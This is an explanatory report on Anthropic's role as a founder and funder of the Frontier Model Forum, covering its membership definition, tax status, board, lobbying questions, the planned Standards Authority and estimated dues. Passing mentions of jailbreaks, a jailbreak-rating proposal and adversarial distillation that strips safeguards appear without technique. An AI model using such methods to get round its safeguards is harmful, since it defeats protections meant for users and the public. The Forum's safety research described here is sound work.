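# Anthropic as a founding member and funder of the Frontier Model Forum

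## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and why did Anthropic help to found it?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic founded it with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. The Forum gives experts from these competing companies a place to agree on safety practices, support research and exchange warnings about risks. Member firms' fees fund its work. According to its *Our mission* page, the Forum focuses mainly on significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber threats.

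### What counts as a frontier model

"Frontier" refers to the leading edge of what AI models can do. Because that edge keeps moving, the Forum needs a definition to decide which companies may join. The founders gave their first definition in a joint announcement on 26 July 2023, which Anthropic (2023) published on its website. They described frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Only companies that develop and deploy such models could become members.

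Almost no model satisfies this definition if it is read literally, because a model that beats everything in existence becomes an existing model as soon as its developer releases it. The definition closely resembles the scope note in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies had made five days earlier. Where those commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any then released, and the note lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan among the released ones. That limit makes sense for promises about future products, but it works badly as a membership test because it would have excluded Anthropic's best model of the day. The founders presumably meant companies on course to build the next generation of models.

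By September 2024 the Forum had a more workable definition, which it still uses. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", based on ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

Suppose four companies each have one current model, and a single test scores capability from 0 to 100. Company A released a model last month that scores 85, the highest of any. Company B's new model scores 80, Company C's scores 65 and Company D's scores 55. The best model that has been in wide use for at least a year scores 60. Under the 2023 wording, a model has to beat 85, so B, C and D do not qualify, and A qualifies only if it has a better model on the way. Under the later wording, a model has to beat 60, so A, B and C qualify but D does not. The Forum says it chose the broader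 definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

In 2024, applicants to the Frontier Model Forum needed more than a capable model. They had to show that they review the safety of their models throughout development and use, and that such a review can delay or suspend a release. They also had to support outside safety research and commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and helping to fund them for at least three years.

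### What kind of organisation it is

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization under US tax law, a category that also includes chambers of commerce and trade associations. The IRS describes a business league of this type as an association of persons with a common business interest. It must work to improve conditions across a whole line of business rather than perform services for individual members, and none of its net earnings may go to private shareholders. In exchange, it pays no income tax on its exempt activities.

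A charity falls under a different paragraph, 501(c)(3), and must operate exclusively for the exempt purposes set out in the law. Donors can generally deduct their gifts from their taxes. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities, and it may not take part in election campaigns. A business league may lobby on anything relevant to its purpose, although it may have to tell members what share of their dues it spent on lobbying or pay a tax on that amount. The Forum states that it provides public benefits and does not lobby, although its tax status would allow it to lobby.

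The Forum is also not a regulator, since it has plenty of knowledge and research money but no power to make rules. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, a Fortune article (Confino, 2023), quotes Mark Fagan, a lecturer in public policy at Harvard, on the difference. Fagan said companies bring detailed knowledge and money for research, while the regulator's asset is that "they put a rule in place".

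The Forum is harder to distinguish from a standards body, because it publishes shared definitions and recommended practices. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office (OMB, 2020), sets out what the US government expects of a "voluntary consensus standards body". The process must be open to interested parties, follow documented procedures, offer appeals and aim at general agreement. It must also be balanced, so that no single interest dominates the decisions. Federal agencies must use the resulting standards instead of government-written ones unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. An association that admits only frontier developers, under a board of their representatives, does not appear to meet the balance requirement. The Forum does not claim to meet it, and says its role is to "support standards development".

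Three of the Forum's four founders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, now want a separate standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The new body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Its standards would cover pre-release testing, the reporting of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), though its enforcement powers remain undefined. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. According to a Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the new body is meant to differ from the Forum by having more power to enforce and being able to take part in testing, although its planners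 have not decided whether it should run tests itself. The plan suggests that the three companies do not see the Forum, in its present form, as the place for enforced standards.

### From the White House to the announcement

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

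In the second commitment, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. According to the White House text, such a forum could help companies share information about new capabilities and emerging threats, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and could set up technical working groups on priority areas. The companies also promised to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia. Because the pledge was to establish *or join* a forum, Anthropic could have met it by joining a suitable existing organisation. One candidate was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 whose founders included Google and Microsoft.

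The following Tuesday, 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate panel. CNN (2023) reported that his main concern was large-scale misuse of AI in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and, above all, biology. He warned that in two to three years AI might give people without specialist knowledge enough help to make a working biological weapon.

The four founders announced the Forum the next day. They did not mention the White House commitments by name, referring only to important contributions by the US government among others, but the wording of the two texts shows that they are connected. Both refer to helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology". Both also contain a promise to help with society's greatest challenges, with the same three examples in the same order: climate change, early cancer detection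 and cyber threats. It also seems unlikely that four large companies conceived, negotiated and announced a joint organisation in five days, so they were probably preparing the Forum while they negotiated the commitments.

Ee and O'Brien, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wrote at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the Forum lent weight to the commitments. They added that White House support for information sharing might ease an older worry that antitrust law could limit cooperation between competitors on safety. They also noted that three of the seven signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, had not joined. An OpenAI spokeswoman called the Forum "an initial launch" and said that other companies were welcome, according to Zakrzewski and Tiku's Washington Post report, *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*.

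For the first year the founders named three areas of work: identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and helping companies and governments share information. Under research they listed six topics:

- adversarial robustness, or how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it misbehave;
- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal computations;
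- scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check;
- independent research access, so that outsiders can study the models;
- emergent behaviours, which appear in a model without its developers having planned them;
- anomaly detection, or spotting unusual inputs and behaviour.

The first priority was a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks for frontier models.

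The founders promised to set up an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and perspectives within "the coming months". They also promised a charter, governance and funding arrangements, and a working group and executive board to lead the effort. They planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design within weeks. In May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page still carried the same promises, including an advisory board within months.

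### Four aims, then three mandates

The founders announced four aims in 2023. The Forum now states three mandates, which correspond to the original aims as follows.

| Aim announced in July 2023 | Mandate today |
|---|---|
| Advance AI safety research and enable independent, standardised evaluations | Advance the science of frontier AI safety and security |
| Identify best practices and help the public understand the technology | Identify best practices and support standards development |
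| Share knowledge about trust and safety risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies | Facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry |
| Support applications that address society's greatest challenges | None |

The Frontier Model Forum had already dropped the fourth aim by September 2024, when its *Our mission* page listed three. All that remains of it is a hope that safe models will "meet society's most pressing needs". The Forum's home page still lists four "core objectives", but the fourth is now information sharing.

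Dropping the fourth aim from the mandates was a smaller change than it seems. None of the three areas of work for the first year concerned cancer or the climate, so the aim never had a programme behind it. It was probably added to the announcement with the rest of the White House language. The mandates also omit helping the public understand AI, which was part of the second aim.

The Forum's narrower scope may matter more in practice. In 2023 the founders spoke of mitigating "a wide range of potential risks", and the White House commitments they had just signed covered bias, discrimination and privacy alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum's present focus on public safety and security leaves most of those social harms to other organisations. This focus is also close to the list of dangers Amodei gave the Senate the day before the launch, although the overlap does not show that Anthropic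 was responsible for the choice.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the motives others saw

Anthropic's public explanation at the launch was a short statement by Amodei. He said that Anthropic was excited to work with industry, civil society, government and academia on safe and responsible AI development, and that the Forum would have "a vital role in coordinating best practices" and in spreading safety research. The statement does not explain why Anthropic wanted a new organisation or what it expected to gain as a founder. The other founders' executives spoke in similarly general terms.

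Anthropic gives a slightly more specific account in a later summary of its voluntary commitments, published on its Transparency Hub and last updated in July 2026. It lists its founding membership of the Forum first under "Information Sharing on Risks", and adds that the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with a broader range of third parties. Under global technical standards, Anthropic says that it co-founded the Forum and is an active member. It connects its information sharing with commitments including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Both came after the Forum was founded, so they cannot have been reasons for founding it. The White House pledge could have been a reason, and the dates and wording make it the best-supported explanation for the timing, but Anthropic does not give it as a reason in either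 place.

Apart from the charge that the Forum would become a lobby, the main unflattering motive outside observers suggested was that the companies hoped to avoid stricter regulation. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'* relayed this criticism from a Financial Times article quoting Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender argued that talk of machines taking over distracts from present harms such as data theft and surveillance, and that "the regulation needs to come externally". Zakrzewski and Tiku reported that consumer advocates had made a similar complaint about earlier self-regulatory bodies in social media, saying that they divert policymakers from passing laws.

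The timing fits that reading, since CNN placed the launch just ahead of an expected push by US and European lawmakers for binding rules. The timing fits Anthropic's own account equally well, because the companies had publicly promised a forum on Friday and had good reason to produce one by Wednesday. The critics were describing the industry as a whole and argued from its past conduct, without evidence about what Anthropic in particular intended. When Confino asked the four founders for comment, Anthropic did not respond, and the other three pointed to the press release.

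## Who runs the Forum, and what say does Anthropic have in it?

Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the Forum, and a board of representatives from the member firms oversees him. Each member firm, including Anthropic, appoints one director. That gave Anthropic one of four company seats at the start, and it has been entitled to one of six since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

### The executive director

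The four founders announced Meserole's appointment on 25 October 2023, three months after the launch, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. He had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His task was to help the Forum fulfil its four launch aims, including the one about society's biggest challenges that it later dropped.

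Much of Meserole's earlier work was on security policy. According to *Chris Meserole*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists, he organised an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. He also co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Technology companies had founded that forum to deal with terrorist content on their platforms, so he already knew how competing companies cooperate on a shared danger.

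Meserole also speaks for the Forum in public. On 4 June 2026 he testified before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape*, the other witnesses were Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence, Jack Cable of the security company Corridor and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

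In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. He said that in early 2025 researchers forecast that the best score on a well-known software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%, slightly above the forecast.

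He said the most exposed are small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Their defences are often weak, and automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that until recently rarely justified a skilled attacker's time. He also warned about industrial-scale adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, against the provider's terms. The copy gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

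He mostly suggested building on what exists. He wanted defenders to get advanced AI tools before attackers do, and researchers to develop harder cybersecurity tests. He asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law.

### The board and Anthropic's seat

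The Forum has one class of voting members, each of which may appoint one director, according to its first Form 990 (July 2023 to June 2024), reproduced on Siviq, a website that presents non-profits' tax returns. Founders therefore have no greater voting rights than companies that join later. The Forum also reported that no one outside the board has to approve the board's decisions. Anthropic's formal say therefore comes through its director, although its experts can influence the content of the Forum's work by taking part in workstreams.

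Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, held Anthropic's board seat until October 2023. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of global affairs, has held it since. The other directors in the filing are Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Nicklas Lundblad of Google DeepMind and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. The Forum did not pay the company directors, who each worked about one hour a week for it, compared with Meserole's forty. They could approve plans and oversee Meserole in that time, but they could hardly have managed the work themselves. Meserole had no staff until March 2024.

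The Forum reported five voting members of its board, four of them independent. The filing does not show who was counted in either number. The five were most likely Meserole and the four companies' directors, because Clark had left by the end of the year and the form marks Meserole as a director as well as an officer. If only member firms can appoint directors, and each appoints one, it is unclear how Meserole got a seat. He may have held it because of his office.

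On this form, a director counts as "independent" if, roughly, the Forum does not pay the director and has no significant business dealings with the director or the director's family. The definition does not require independence from the AI companies, so four employees of the companies that fund the Forum would qualify. Meserole would not, because he is a paid officer.

In that first year, the Forum had a conflict-of-interest policy and required each director to sign a yearly statement agreeing to comply with it. It had no whistleblower policy. The Forum said it spent the year writing its basic governing documents, so it may have adopted one since.

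### How the board changed when Amazon and Meta joined

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its papers and news. The first Form 990 names no director from either company, although the year it covers ended six weeks later. Both appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, which lists six directors:

| Member firm | Director | Position at the firm |
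|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of global AI policy work at Amazon Web Services |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

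Most of these directors work in policy or public affairs, and none has a job title in technical research. Sellitto and Crampton are the only two who appear in the first filing, so Anthropic has had more continuity on the board than Google or OpenAI.

Anthropic's share of the company seats fell from 25% to about 17%. If Meserole also has a vote, Anthropic's share of the votes fell from 20% to about 14%. The annual report does not list him as a board member, so he may no longer have a vote.

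The effect on Anthropic's bargaining position depends on the majority a decision requires, which the filing does not give. If only the companies' directors vote and a simple majority decides, a proposal needed three votes when there were four directors, so Anthropic and one other company could block it. With six directors, a proposal would need four votes, and Anthropic would need two allies to block it. The four founders could still pass anything they agree on, even if Amazon and Meta both object. In practice, a small association that depends on its members' goodwill probably decides most things by agreement, which would make Anthropic's influence greater than its share of the votes.

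The admission criteria also limit who can dilute Anthropic's vote. Besides safety reviews, support for research and a three-year commitment, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as of June 2025, lists two public requirements: a firm must acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and it must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The research it supports must include studies of AI's effects on society. A firm must also show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which is looser than in 2023, when the founders wanted companies that do both. These are conditions of entry, and the page contains no procedure for checking that a member still meets them or for expelling one that does not.

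All six companies were members on 4 June 2026, when Meserole named them in his testimony. The Forum's list of publications and news, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no announcement that a member has left. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November on the Forum's proposal for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Supporting statements from companies are a poor guide to membership in a case like this, because a company such as Meta could give none and still be a member.

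### The advisory board that never appeared

When the founders appointed Meserole, they repeated their launch promise of an advisory board within "the coming months". In September 2024 the Forum still wrote on its web page that it expected a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society to inform its work, but it no longer gave a date. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence from the page. Its annual report lists no advisers, and its list of announcements since 2023 does not include the creation of such a board.

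The Forum therefore seems to have dropped the plan without saying so. It may consult a group of advisers privately, but that would not do what the founders promised, which was to bring a range of outside views into decisions about strategy. Outsiders take part in some of the Forum's workshops, but none appears to have a formal role in governing it. The AI Safety Fund, a separate pot of research grants, was also to have an advisory committee with independent experts, but its job was to help administer the grants.

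### Is the Forum a lobby?

On the day of the launch, Fortune ran Confino's article under a headline that called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, the Harvard lecturer Confino interviewed, defined lobbying broadly, so that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. He assumed that companies approach policymakers to serve their shareholders, not out of altruism. He expected lawmakers to depend on the companies because only insiders know how a model was built and what data went into it. He thought policymakers, not the organisation, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

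The Forum says it does not lobby. Meserole repeated this in a footnote to his testimony, citing a policy against lobbying, and told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures.

The Forum's tax return partly supports the claim. In Schedule C, the return's section on political activity, business leagues that collect dues state whether they made "only in-house lobbying expenditures of $2,000 or less". The Forum answered yes, which rules out hiring a lobbying firm but not spending a small amount of staff time on lobbying. It also reported no political campaign activity.

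However, this return covers only the year to June 2024, and the Forum's listed submissions to the US government all came later. It has published five:

- September 2024, on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about the misuse of AI models;
- December 2024, on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, for the US AI Safety Institute;
- March 2025, on the government's planned AI Action Plan;
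- September 2025, on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI;
- March 2026, on the security of AI agents, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute.

Four of the five are on technical subjects, and in each case an agency had asked for comments. Federal lobbying disclosure law does not generally count replies to such published requests as lobbying contacts, and it does not count testimony to a congressional committee either. The Forum can therefore do all of this and still say accurately that, in the legal sense, it does not lobby.

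By Fagan's broader definition, the Forum tries to influence policy, and some of what it asks for would benefit its members. Clearer antitrust guidance would make it safer for them to exchange information. Action against adversarial distillation would protect the public from models without safeguards, but it would also protect the members' commercial lead. The Forum publishes its comments and testimony, so this influence is at least open to inspection. The companies also press their case individually. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published its own framework for federal AI governance in June 2026.

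### Can companies police themselves?

A more serious criticism is that frontier developers control the Forum. They appoint its directors, pay its costs and decide what information they share with one another through it. The Forum has no evident power to fine members that ignore its recommended practices, suspend their releases or even reprimand them publicly.

The facts behind this criticism are correct, but the Forum does not present itself as a regulator. It offers shared definitions, research and a confidential channel for warnings, and companies may speak more freely in a body that cannot punish them. The criticism is stronger when governments or the public treat Forum membership as evidence that someone is checking the companies, because nobody at the Forum has that job.

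Thomas's proposal shows how much would have to change to create it. He describes self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Membership is compulsory, the rules have the force of law, and the supervising agency can direct or veto what the organisation does. For AI, Thomas would have the organisation's staff examine developers' practices, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. The organisation would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the agency would keep the power to suspend models or impose large fines.

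He also argues against giving each company its own seat, as the Forum does. Individual seats make it easier for one firm to push for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, and they make the board unwieldy once independent governors join. He proposes that the developers elect a smaller group of industry governors, who would serve alongside a majority of independent ones. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and it counts people as independent only if they have no material business relationship with a member firm. None of the six directors in the Forum's annual report would meet that standard.

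Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would borrow from FINRA, a body the government supervises. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release, funded mostly by industry. According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published in September, reports that they decided to go ahead without government oversight.

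| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Research, recommended practices, information sharing | Standards for testing before release, incident reporting and certifying auditors | Binding rules, examinations and enforcement |
| Government supervision | None | None planned | An agency approves rules and can overrule the body |
| Board | One director per member firm | Not yet public | Majority independent, industry governors elected |
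| Sanctions | None evident | Not yet defined | Extra testing and monitoring, with suspensions and large fines left to the agency |

In late September 2026 the Authority was still a plan. Its name was tentative, and the working group was considering well-known figures for chief executive.

The plan has already drawn a sharper form of the criticism that the Forum faces. Stan cites Bill Gates, who said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. His objection applies more strongly to the Authority than to the Forum, because a body that sets standards could raise costs for smaller competitors in a way the Forum's voluntary papers cannot.

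Anthropic does not argue that industry bodies can replace government. Under its June 2026 white paper, as Thomas describes it, a combination of financial thresholds would determine which companies fall under federal rules. The following month, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had called for common standards. Amodei went further on 12 September and called for slower AI development.

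Anthropic also had a practical reason to want settled rules. When it released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and lifted them only after informal negotiations. This history makes the Authority look more like a fallback than Anthropic's first choice. At the Forum, the companies choose the watchdogs, and the Authority would still leave open the problem of who chooses them, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) put in its headline.

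## How much does Anthropic pay towards the Forum?

Anthropic helps fund the Forum through membership dues, but the amount it pays does not appear to be public. The Forum's accounts suggest an average of about $500,000 a year per member firm, and possibly less in the first year. Anthropic may pay more or less than the average.

The Frontier Model Forum does not break down its members' fees by company on its website, and its annual report gives only total revenue. Its tax return does not show what each member paid either. Non-profits generally list large contributions by donor in Schedule B of the return, but the Forum recorded its income as membership dues and its contributions as zero, so it reported that it did not have to complete the schedule. The IRS removes donors' names from the public copies for most non-profits anyway, so later returns are unlikely to reveal what Anthropic pays.

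Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is also unlikely to include the figure. US securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor, and a fee of this size would not affect the finances of a company as large as Anthropic.

### The first year's accounts

The most detailed figures come from the Forum's first Form 990, which covers July 2023 to June 2024. Siviq reproduces it under the Forum's tax number, 93-3755892.

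| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Membership dues | $2,000,000 |
| Other income | $1,096 |
| Total revenue | $2,001,096 |
| Total expenses | $1,026,420 |
| Surplus for the year, and net assets at its end | $974,676 |
| Money still due to the Forum | $500,000 |
| Contributions received | $0 |
| Grants paid | $0 |

The surplus equals the net assets because the Forum started the year with nothing. It spent only about half its revenue, which is unsurprising given how late in the year it began hiring.

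The Forum had $403,356 in cash and savings, enough for nearly five months of spending at the first year's average rate. Its net assets were higher because it uses accrual accounting, which records income when an organisation earns it, even if the money has not yet arrived. More than half of the net assets consisted of the $500,000 the Forum had not yet received. An accounting firm prepared the return, but no independent accountant had audited or reviewed the Forum's financial statements.

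Staff were the largest cost, at $401,888, or 39% of spending. Of this, $288,172 went to officers and directors, which means Meserole, since the company directors worked unpaid. Another part of the return lists his pay as $88,172, but that part asks for pay by calendar year, and in 2023 he worked for the Forum only from October.

Legal fees came next, at $202,278, followed by advertising and promotion at $165,105. The Forum also spent $77,864 on miscellaneous outside services and $73,882 on travel. The large legal bill makes sense, since the Forum wrote its governing documents and admission criteria that year. The advertising spending is harder to explain, and the Forum gave no reason for it in the return.

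### Revenue in the second year

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for FY2024 and $3 million for FY2025. It divides the Forum's spending into programmes, administration and development. "Development" seems to mean recruiting members and securing funds, since the Forum used the word that way in its tax return.

| | Programmes | Administration | Development |
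|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 (probable) | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| FY2025 (probable) | 61% | 35% | 4% |

The percentages are probably matched to the right years, since a new organisation would be expected to spend a larger share of its money on setting itself up. If so, about $565,000 of the first year's spending went to programmes, $431,000 to administration and $31,000 to development. The annual report doesn't give total spending for FY2025, but if the Forum spent all $3 million of that year's revenue, about $1.8 million would have gone to programmes, more than three times as much as the year before.

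The Forum has labelled its fiscal years in two ways. In its tax return, it calls the year from July 2023 to June 2024 "FY 2023". In its annual report, it most likely calls the same year FY2024, after the calendar year in which it ended. The revenue in the two documents matches. The annual report also includes results for FY2025, and its latest event dates from November 2025. The Forum could hardly have reported those results if FY2025 ended in June 2026, because the year would still have been under way.

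The Forum's second tax return, for the year to June 2025, would settle the matter. It was due by mid-May 2026, even with the usual six-month extension. In June 2026 Siviq still showed only the first return, but this is weak evidence that the Forum filed late, since the IRS can take months to release returns. The second return should show the year's exact dues and the Forum's spending, but probably not what each member paid.

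### Estimating an average share

The simplest estimate is that each member paid $500,000 a year. If only the four founders paid dues in the first year, and all paid the same, each paid $2,000,000 ÷ 4 = $500,000. Amazon and Meta then joined, and equal dues from six members the following year would have been $3,000,000 ÷ 6 = $500,000 each. Revenue therefore grew in proportion to membership, which is consistent with a flat fee for every company.

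The $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of the first year also equals one such share. It was almost certainly dues, because the Forum had only $1,096 of other income all year. One founder may have paid late, but it could equally have been two bills of $250,000, perhaps to the two companies that had just joined. The Forum did not say who owed the money, so the sum is consistent with the estimate but does not confirm it.

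The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the four founders paid the same amount. Google and Microsoft were far larger than Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and an association can charge larger members more. If Google and Microsoft had paid $750,000 each and the other two $250,000 each, the total would still have been $2 million, and Anthropic would have paid half the average.

Some associations charge different members different fees. The AI Alliance, a network of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, has an industry association with the same tax status as the Forum, and it sets dues by membership tier. Anchor members, who join by invitation, pay $75,000 a year and get a seat on a steering committee. But the Forum's members have equal votes, which makes equal dues more likely but does not require them.

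It is also uncertain who paid in the first year. Amazon and Meta joined only six weeks before the year closed. The Forum may have billed them for a full year, for those six weeks or not at all, and the choice changes the average considerably:

| Who paid, assuming equal annual rates | Calculation | Annual dues per firm |
|---|---|---|
| First year, founders only | $2,000,000 ÷ 4 | $500,000 |
| First year, founders in full, Amazon and Meta for six weeks | $2,000,000 ÷ 4.23 | about $473,000 |
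| First year, all six in full | $2,000,000 ÷ 6 | about $333,000 |
| Second year, all six in full | $3,000,000 ÷ 6 | $500,000 |

The 4.23 in the second row is four full shares plus two shares for 42 days out of 366. Of the three possibilities for the first year, the founders-only version fits best, because four payments of $500,000 make exactly $2,000,000. A board would be unlikely to set a fee of $333,333.33 or to reach a round total by charging for part of a year. The board might instead have agreed on a budget of $2 million and divided it by the number of members, in which case the average rose by half the next year.

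Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. The annual report gives $2,000,000 for a year in which revenue was $2,001,096, so the $3,000,000 it gives for the second year may also be rounded. If the Forum rounded to the nearest $100,000, the average for that year is between about $492,000 and $508,000.

Lastly, the Forum's annual report may use the tax return's fiscal-year labels. If so, the $2 million for FY2024 covers July 2024 to June 2025, when the Forum had six members throughout, and the average would be about $333,000 per member. This is unlikely, for the reasons given above, but it would also give the lower figure.

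An average of $500,000 per member is therefore the best estimate for the second year and a reasonable one for the first. Anthropic may pay more or less than this average.

### The three-year commitment

The Frontier Model Forum requires three years of financial support from applicants but does not state the amount. Three years would cost a member $1.5 million at an average of $500,000 a year, or about $1 million at $333,000 a year.

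It is less clear whether Anthropic made this commitment. The Forum wrote its criteria for new members during its first year, when Anthropic already belonged, and has not published the founders' commitments to one another. If the founders accepted the same terms from July 2023, their three years ended in the summer of 2026. Anthropic was still a member in June 2026, so it probably paid dues for all or nearly all of that time. On the same terms, Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027.

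A minimum term protects the Forum more than it burdens the companies. If all members pay the same, an association with six members loses about a sixth of its income when one leaves. The Forum had only a few months' cash at the end of its first year, and it would have struggled to hire permanent staff if any member could have stopped paying at short notice.

### How large the Forum's budget is

The Forum is small compared with other organisations in AI safety. METR, a research non-profit that tests how well frontier models can carry out long tasks on their own, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Its revenue was nearly seven times the Forum's in the year to June 2024 and about four and a half times the Forum's $3 million in the following year, though METR's calendar year overlaps with only half of each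 of those years. METR spent about $4.1 million on salaries alone, more than the Forum took in during either year.

The two organisations do different work, which accounts for some of the gap. METR runs its own experiments and pays the researchers who carry them out. The Forum relies heavily on working-group experts whose salaries Anthropic, Google and the other members pay. Their time does not appear in the Forum's accounts as income or a cost. Anthropic therefore contributes more than its dues, perhaps much more, but nobody has published how many hours its staff put in.

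METR paid its best-paid technical employees between about $215,000 and $245,000 in 2024, so an average share of $500,000 would cover roughly two of them before benefits and taxes. Losing that sum would be serious for the Forum, but Anthropic's decision about whether to pay it is unlikely to depend on whether it can afford to.

### The AI Safety Fund is separate

The AI Safety Fund pays for research by people outside the companies, and its money is separate from the dues. The four founders announced it on 25 October 2023 with more than $10 million, the Frontier Model Forum reported at the time. The money came from the founders, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The founders presented the fund as a way to help keep their White House promise to let outsiders find and report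 weaknesses in their models. The Forum's annual report puts the fund at $12 million. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. That makes at least $9.2 million, but Meserole writes in the same report that the fund had allocated more than $10 million, so he may have counted other awards. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that manages joint projects for other organisations, ran the fund at first. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The remaining money is for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

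The fund's accounts were clearly separate from the Forum's at first, although the founders announced the fund together with Meserole's appointment and the same four companies pay into both. The fund opened its first grant round in April 2024, yet the Forum reported no contributions and no grants for the year to June 2024. Philanthropists supplied part of the fund's $10 million and no one has published the individual gifts, so dividing the total by four shows neither what Anthropic gave the fund nor what it pays the Forum. The accounts may have become less separate when the Forum took over from Meridian. The $3 million for FY2025 probably includes little of the fund's money, because Meridian announced its closure only in the last month of that year and the Forum describes the figure as operating revenue. If some is included, average dues were below $500,000. The year from July 2025 to June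 2026 is more likely to show a change, because it includes the second grant round. If the Forum received the fund's money and paid those grants from its own accounts, its total revenue and spending could jump by several million dollars without any member paying higher dues. An estimate of Anthropic's share from that year's return should therefore use membership dues rather than total revenue.

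## What have the Forum's workstreams produced, and what has Anthropic contributed?

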